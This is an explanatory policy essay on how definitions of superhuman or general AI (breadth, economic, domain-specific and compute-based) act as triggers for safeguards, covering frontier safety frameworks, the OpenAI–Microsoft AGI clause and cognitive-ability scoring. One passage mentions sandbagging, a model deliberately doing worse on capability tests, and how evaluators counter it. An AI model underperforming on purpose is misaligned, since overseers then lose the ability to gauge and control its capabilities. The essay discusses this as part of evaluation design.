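# How definitions of superhuman AI capability change when safeguards are triggered

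## How a definition of advanced AI becomes a safety trigger

Governments and AI companies set duties that apply once an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. The developer may then have to guard the model against theft, block dangerous requests, release it only to selected customers or stop training it. Each duty needs a definition of the systems it covers, and the people who write these definitions use different measures. Some compare AI with the whole range of human abilities. Others ask how much paid work it can do, how good it is at one dangerous skill, or how much computing went into its training. These measures can give different answers because AI improves unevenly. A model can beat specialists at finding software flaws and still fail to complete a long project, so whether it counts as "superhuman" depends on which definition applies.

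On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Someone would have to decide what counts as a step and how to tell that a system is about to take one.

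### Four kinds of definition

A breadth-based definition classifies a system by how many human cognitive abilities it matches or exceeds. The strictest version requires all of them. Researchers who survey AI experts use a definition of this sort, "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* as machines outperforming humans at every task.

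Economic definitions classify AI systems by how much paid work they can do or how much money they earn. Sarma and colleagues at the research organization RAND chose one for their study of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly human-level ability across many tasks. They count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter.

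A domain-specific definition names one skill and sets a level for it. For example, the manipulation definition in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result.

An input-based definition measures what went into a system, chiefly training compute, rather than what the system can do. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which puts general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP in a class with extra duties.

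Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, 69 years later. Part of the gap reflects deployment, since full automation requires employers to put the machines to work. Part is probably noise, because rewording the question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same. The forecasts are now out of date, but they imply that a law triggered by the first milestone would take effect decades before one triggered by the second.

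### From definition to safeguard

For a definition of advanced AI to work as a safety trigger, someone has to measure the system against it, a person or body has to decide that the system qualifies, and that decision has to lead to a safeguard.

DeepMind's manipulation threshold shows how this works in practice. Staff first run "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threat scenarios. They give the model extra tools and computing power because outside users may do so too. The company also sets an alert threshold, designed to be reached before the manipulation threshold, because a model may improve before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the manipulation threshold and draw up a response plan. DeepMind then holds back external release until an "appropriate governance function", which it does not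 identify, finds the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards include security measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and deployment measures such as monitoring and identity checks, which make misuse harder.

The trigger is the event that brings a duty into force. Here it is a judgment by people inside the company, based on test results. A compute threshold in a law can work more mechanically, because the developer adds up the operations and compares the total with the threshold.

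The process can fail at any point. A model may do worse on a test than in real use, and may do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells staff to find a test that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. The safeguard may not exist yet, and the people responsible for the decision may have reasons to delay it.

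### The developers' frameworks

Most thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish their capability thresholds and the matching safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

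OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. An area must meet five criteria to be tracked. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe. The harm must also be something people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Each area has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and this level requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model reaches Critical if it poses a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. This level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the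 company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The text dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

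Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for automated research. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures if other companies do not. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

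Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report two reasons for dropping this commitment. First, Anthropic argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Second, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. Anthropic still says it will delay work as needed if it has a very capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else.

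The second reason is a serious problem for any framework in which the developer judges its own model. A heavier safeguard makes a threshold more protective in theory, but it also gives the people reading the test results more reason to find that the model hasn't reached the threshold. Outside review would help, but Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out a lot.

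### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All of the developers' levels described so far are capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before a policy requires action. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable under a policy, counting both its likelihood and its severity. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

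Other industries have worked this way for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well everyone else has prepared. If one copy of a model is behind strong filters and another is free for anyone to download, a capability threshold treats them alike because their capabilities are identical, even though their risks may be very different.

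Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they address harm directly and allow one standard across different dangers, so that a company does not accidentally end up strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological threats. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable.

Nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on models and expert opinion, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to produce a low one. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a moral question. Even among mature industries, the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

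Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then mapping the routes by which a model could cause harm and finding the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

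In 2024 the same three researchers complained that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause disaster and neglected how likely that was. The current frameworks do somewhat better. DeepMind considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models and what rival models already offer, and Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its systems. But both companies express these judgments in words, not numbers. OpenAI comes closest to a numerical threshold. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how likely that harm must be, which a risk threshold also requires.

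### Misses and false alarms

A threshold can fail to trigger safeguards when a model is dangerous (a miss) or trigger them when it isn't (a false alarm). False alarms also do harm, because they can keep a useful model from people or take safety staff away from more important work. Lowering the threshold on a given test leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should grow with how serious and irreversible the harm is. Dutch nuclear rules do this with a formula that limits the probability of an accident killing 10 × N people to 10^-5/N^2 per year. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

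Developers can build in a similar margin with a "cannot rule out" standard, which applies safeguards unless tests show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI used these words in August 2026 about the cyber abilities of its Astra model, and its *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1, after more testing, that the model did reach the Critical level. But safeguards can also apply without such a finding, because if the tests are too easy, every strong model passes them and they cannot show that any of these models is below the threshold.

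### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much the kind of definition matters. Suppose evaluators score AI models on five skills, with 100 as the level of a human expert. Each skill has a weight equal to its share of all wages. A developer releases four models, A to D, in that order.

| | Coding | Cyber | Biology | Planning | Memory | Average, capped at 100 per skill | Wage share of skills at 100 or more |
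|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage weight | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | | |
| Model A | 90 | 105 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 68 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 130 | 150 | 110 | 80 | 40 | 84 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 150 | 190 | 130 | 110 | 70 | 94 | 0.70 |
| Model D | over 100 | over 190 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Now apply four rules.

A domain-specific rule requires safeguards when the cyber score reaches 100. It triggers at model A, which is below expert level at everything else.

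A breadth-based rule requires safeguards when a model's average score reaches 80, with every score above 100 counted as 100. The cap stops points above 100 in one skill from making up for a low score in another. Model B, which scores 40 on memory, averages 84 with the cap, enough to trigger the rule. Without the cap, it would average 102 and appear better than a human expert overall.

An economic rule requires safeguards when the skills a model has at expert level cover more than half of wages. Model B is an expert at coding, cyber and biology, but these make up only a quarter of wages, so further progress in those three skills could not trigger the rule. Model C triggers it because its planning score passes 100, which raises the share to 70%.

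The strictest breadth-based rule requires every skill to reach 100. Memory holds it back until model D.

One developer and one series of models thus give four different dates. Domain-specific rules do not always trigger first. If the cyber threshold were 180 instead of 100, that rule would trigger only at C, after the rule based on the average. If the threshold for the average were 95 instead of 80, its trigger would move from B to D. The date depends on both the kind of definition and the threshold, so debating only one of them leaves the date largely unsettled. An input-based rule could trigger anywhere in the series, since the amount of compute used to train each model cannot be determined from the scores.

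Suppose real harm becomes likely at a cyber score of 150, which makes B the first dangerous model. A cyber bar of 100 gives a false alarm at A, and a bar of 180 misses B. The average rule, with its bar at 80, correctly triggers at B, but only by luck. If model A's cyber score were 150 and its other scores stayed the same, it would be dangerous, but its capped average would still be 68 and the rule would not trigger. If model B's cyber score were only 100, it would no longer be dangerous, but its average would still be 84 and the rule would trigger anyway. The cap makes the average a better measure of breadth, but it also hides the differences in cyber score that determine danger in this example.

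## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies needed a way to decide when that had happened, and OpenAI had already published a definition.

### The Charter's definition and its promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based on paid work, whereas others use the range of human cognitive abilities. The Charter does not explain how to measure "most" work (by hours, wages or number of jobs), whether physical labor counts, or who decides that a system qualifies.

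OpenAI attached one safety duty to this definition. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The companies would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

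Because the trigger is a forecast, the duty should take effect before anyone builds AGI, early enough to stop a race. However, OpenAI itself makes the forecast and decides whether the rival is careful enough to deserve help. If it decides that both conditions are met, it has to give up its own attempt, which gives it a reason to decide that they are not.

The promise still formally stands. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which its nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained concessions. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware obtained a similar commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG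 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but pointed out that OpenAI had left the promise out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

OpenAI's newer statements of principle also omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. None of the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, includes a duty to assist a rival, an omission Euronews reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The passage has no trigger and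 does not require OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI (2026) cited the five principles as its guide in its June policy agenda, although the Charter was still on the company's website that month with the promise intact.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm it still holds to the promise and describe how it would carry it out. Two months later, in the statement calling for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI argued that commercial competition speeds up progress and keeps power from becoming too concentrated. A company can believe this and still agree to stop competing in an emergency, but the promise is a weak safeguard without a known plan for doing so.

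The California agreement also contains a stronger safeguard that does not depend on AGI. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, that it has twice formally requested a delay.

### A license that excluded AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The license did not cover AGI.

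OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could then have lost access to OpenAI's technology immediately, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. The declaration would not have required OpenAI to test the system, protect it from theft or limit its release.

This version still came closer to a safeguard than any later one. OpenAI had reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern, and Not For Private Gain notes that this let the nonprofit decide not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity. By ending Microsoft's claim, the clause would have made it easier for the nonprofit to be careful, but the exclusion itself did not require this. The nonprofit could still have licensed the same system to another company.

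### The $100 billion test

The Charter's wording leaves a lot to the board's judgment, which is a problem for a partner whose license depends on the board's decision. In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. In the passage Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

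The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so its details come from The Information's reporting. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes that report, the systems had to meet the profit test in addition to outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's corporate structure at the time, which capped investors' profits and gave anything above the caps to the nonprofit. OpenAI would meet the test when its systems could earn enough to pay the earliest investors everything they were due. Until then, Microsoft would keep its license. This protected Microsoft if OpenAI's board declared AGI early, but the figure was unrelated to how much harm a system could do.

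Much also depends on the word "ability." An accountant could check whether OpenAI had met the test if the company had to earn the money first. If its systems only had to be capable of earning it, the board could have relied on a financial forecast, which Microsoft could have disputed. The reported wording seems to allow a forecast, although The Decoder paraphrases it as a requirement to generate the returns.

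### The expert panel and the compute limits

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Under it, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*).

Verification of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, though OpenAI would have paid what it owed over a longer period. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if those had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property also lasted only until AGI, as did the requirement that developers access the models exclusively through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But Microsoft would have kept a license to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and a declaration of AGI could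 no longer end that license.

OpenAI wrote that the license to later models came "with appropriate safety guardrails." These are the only words about safety in the published list of terms. OpenAI did not describe the guardrails or say who would choose them, so the phrase does not define a safeguard.

The panel mainly served to settle a conflict between the two companies. Frontier safety frameworks give developers a reason to delay declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold, but OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so could free it from payments and exclusivity. The panel can reject a premature declaration, but it cannot act if OpenAI reaches AGI without declaring it, because it only reviews declarations OpenAI makes.

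Outsiders could not tell how the panel would decide whether AGI had been reached. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not agree on a definition or a timeline.

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, but gave no figures. The thresholds limited an input, compute, although the contract defined AGI in economic terms. They look like protection against a competitor, because they applied only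 "prior to AGI being declared," whereas a safety rule would become stricter as AI approached or passed human ability.

On February 27, 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They did not disclose the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied after the October agreement.

### The end of the clause

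Two months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on April 27, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress." Willison and several news outlets concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
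| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
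| Sales through other clouds | Developer access exclusive to Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | All products allowed on any cloud |

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

The immediate cause was a dispute over cloud computing. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared could violate its contract with OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. Some unconfirmed reports also said that part of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or listing its shares. If so, this condition gave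 OpenAI another financial reason to declare AGI.

By the time OpenAI used the phrase "AGI era" at the release of GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, no payment to Microsoft depended on it.

### Has AI met the work test?

The Charter's definition and the reported profit test are both economic, and 2026 data differ widely on how close OpenAI is to meeting them.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is one of the most direct measures of AI's ability to do paid work. It uses projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

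In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

This is still less than half, and even a score above 50% would not establish that the Charter's definition had been met. "At least as good" is an easier standard than "outperform," the Charter's word. More importantly, the index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer and send to a client. It leaves out nursing, construction and cooking, as well as office jobs that consist mostly of dealing with other people.

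Suppose, for illustration, that work of the kind in the index makes up 40% of all paid work. An AI that could do 41.3% of it would cover about 17% of the total. Even an AI with a perfect score would cover only 40%, which is not "most." A system that did every computer-based job better than people could be extremely dangerous, but if physical labor counts, it would not meet the Charter's definition until somebody built good enough robots.

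The index can also understate how useful AI is, because a project fails if the final product isn't good enough, even when the agent did most of the work and a person could fix the rest in an hour. The score therefore doesn't measure how much paid work AI has already taken over. But the Charter's definition of AGI refers to highly autonomous systems, so it makes sense to count only finished projects.

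### Has OpenAI met the profit test?

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The loss is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

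The company lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. It lost $21 billion over those two quarters, before share-based pay. At the end of September, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. At that rate, it would need two years to make $100 billion in profit even if it had no costs.

AI moved much closer to AGI over the year by the work test, while OpenAI's losses grew. These losses do not prove that its systems lack the "ability" to generate $100 billion, because a company can lose money by spending heavily on its next models and might become profitable if it stopped. In that case, whether the systems have this ability depends on how much the company chooses to invest as well as on what the models can do.

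Whether an AI system meets a profit test also depends on prices and competition. Suppose a system does a job for which a person would charge $100, and running it costs $20. Without competitors, its developer could charge $60 and make $40. If a rival releases an equally good system and charges $25, the first developer has to match that price, and its profit falls to $5 even though its system is no less capable. If many companies build very capable AI at about the same time, competition could keep profits so low that none of them ever meets the test.

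OpenAI already faces some of this pressure. It lowered prices on its latest models to attract business customers, 金融界 reports. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Some of OpenAI's revenue also depends little on how well its models perform. In August the company said its advertising business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, and more advertising could bring it closer to the profit test without any change in its models.

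A profit test is especially bad at detecting danger. If a developer withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell, the model earns nothing and adds to the company's losses. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity in the same quarter that the company lost $10.9 billion, so a safety rule based on the $100 billion profit test would not have triggered.

### The case for the clause

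Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the AGI clause for a commercial contract, so it would be unfair to blame them for writing a poor safety rule. A company that invests billions of dollars needs to know when its rights will end. A definition based on "most economically valuable work" could lead to a lawsuit in which each side hires economists to argue about what counts as work, whereas courts and auditors are used to measuring profits. The profit threshold also served the parties' aim of letting early investors get their full return before OpenAI took back its most valuable technology.

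I find most of this defense convincing, but financial figures are less reliable than it implies. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A test based on the "ability" to make future profits would be even easier to dispute. The April 2026 agreement uses dates and a cap to divide the money, which are easier to check than profits or AGI.

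The contract also gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposing financial interests in how the term "AGI", which appears in OpenAI's mission, was used. While the clause was in force, an OpenAI statement that it had built AGI could have been a warning to the public, a negotiating tactic, or both. A government that wanted to use such a statement to trigger safeguards would have had to work out which it was.

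## Scoring AI against the range of human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The definition leaves out money because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field's claims.

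### Ten abilities, each worth 10%

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most major IQ tests. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and checking which results rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, psychologists infer that these tests measure one underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction below those.

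Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory and give each one 10% of the total score to reward breadth. They leave out physical skills.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
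| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what other people believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
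| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller parts with their own points and tests. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must score above 85% on questions about everyday physics and above 80% on questions about moral judgment, without using a search engine. It gets no partial credit. In science, a model gets one point for earning the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in physics, chemistry or biology, and two points for earning it in at least two of those subjects. American high-school students take these exams for college credit. A model gets all three writing points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the entrance exam for US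 graduate schools.

Developers sometimes train models on questions very like those in a test, so the evaluator should also rephrase questions and try new ones. This makes the score harder to game than one from a fixed set of questions. Anyone can do the grading by hand, but two careful graders may reach different totals.

Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 scored any points for storing long-term memories. The tests for this ability involve recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday, or a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a given cube. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because it could not process images or sound.

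GPT-5 could do calculus but could not remember the previous day. Tests for people have little need to check for this combination because it is rare in humans. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a century of testing humans does not show that the same tests measure the same abilities in machines.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had no scores for the models that raised safety concerns at AI companies that year.

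### How a model can become more dangerous without scoring higher

The ten abilities include neither programming nor computer security. Biology appears only as a high-school exam, and GPT-4 already had both points available for science in 2023. A later model could progress from passing that exam to designing a new virus without gaining a point, whereas GPT-5 gained four points for transcribing speech.

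Suppose a law had required safeguards at a score of 60%. GPT-5, which scored 57%, could have reached 61% by learning to keep a beat, judge simple music, blend the sounds of words and speak a little more naturally. These gains would have triggered the safeguards unnecessarily. If it had instead learned to break into power grids, its score would have stayed at 57% and the law would not have required safeguards.

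Separately from AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI," which can engineer and produce new pathogens, "Cyberwarfare AI," which can attack critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI," which can carry out all of AI research and development by itself. They write that such systems can arrive before or after AGI, and they do not present AGI as the point where danger begins.

The score also doesn't count ability above the level of a highly proficient educated adult. GPT-5 has all ten points for mathematics, and a model that solved research problems no mathematician could solve would have the same ten. The scale therefore doesn't measure superhuman ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence only in words, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

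If most skills improve together, a rising total can still be a sign of dangerous skills that nobody tested. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. But the total becomes a weaker sign as models reach the maximum score on more abilities, because those abilities can keep improving without adding points.

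A composite score without a cap avoids this. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks in an index that rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Because the index has no ceiling at the human level, it can track models well beyond that level. For the same reason, a regulator cannot tell from the score alone whether a model is "human level" or "dangerous" and would have to work out separately what a model with that score can do.

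### Average, minimum and maximum

The total is an average of ten scores, and other ways of combining them give very different results. In the next table, each ability is scored from 0 to 100.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |
| Lowest ability (minimum) | 0 | 0 |
| Highest ability (maximum) | 80 | 100 |
| Number of abilities at 100 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5 would have triggered a maximum rule with a threshold of 100 because it reads, writes and does mathematics at the level of an educated adult. Abilities at that level are no reason to restrict a model. A maximum rule makes sense only if every ability on the list is dangerous and has a suitable threshold of its own, which makes it equivalent to a set of domain-specific rules.

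A minimum rule has the opposite problem. Both models scored zero under it because neither could store memories, so the scores showed none of the progress between them. It is the strictest breadth-based rule, and in the invented example of four models, only model D met it. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to arguing for it when they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

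Scoring AI against the range of human cognitive abilities works better for a model acting alone than for one with a person's help. A criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack can keep track of earlier progress for it, from memory or in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar workarounds, such as pasting an entire codebase into a model's working memory or connecting the model to a search engine to reduce hallucinations. They call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They may well be right about generality, but for safety it matters more whether a workaround is good enough to cause harm, and even a brittle one can be enough for an attack to succeed.

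Poor memory has a limited effect on an average score. A model that cannot store memories can still score as high as 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading" in this case because the model would have a kind of amnesia. A safety rule with a 90% threshold would cover a model with that score, but a rule with a 95% threshold never would, no matter how dangerous the model became in other ways. The three memory abilities account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked.

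The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 would score about 66% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, but 50% if the three memory abilities counted double instead. With a legal threshold of 60%, the choice of weights would decide whether the law applied. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

### DeepMind's grid of depth and breadth

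In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid setting a single threshold for AGI. They separated performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do at that level. The examples in their grid of performance and generality date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
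|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
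| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. For example, to count as Competent at English writing, a system must match the median person who is literate and fluent in English.

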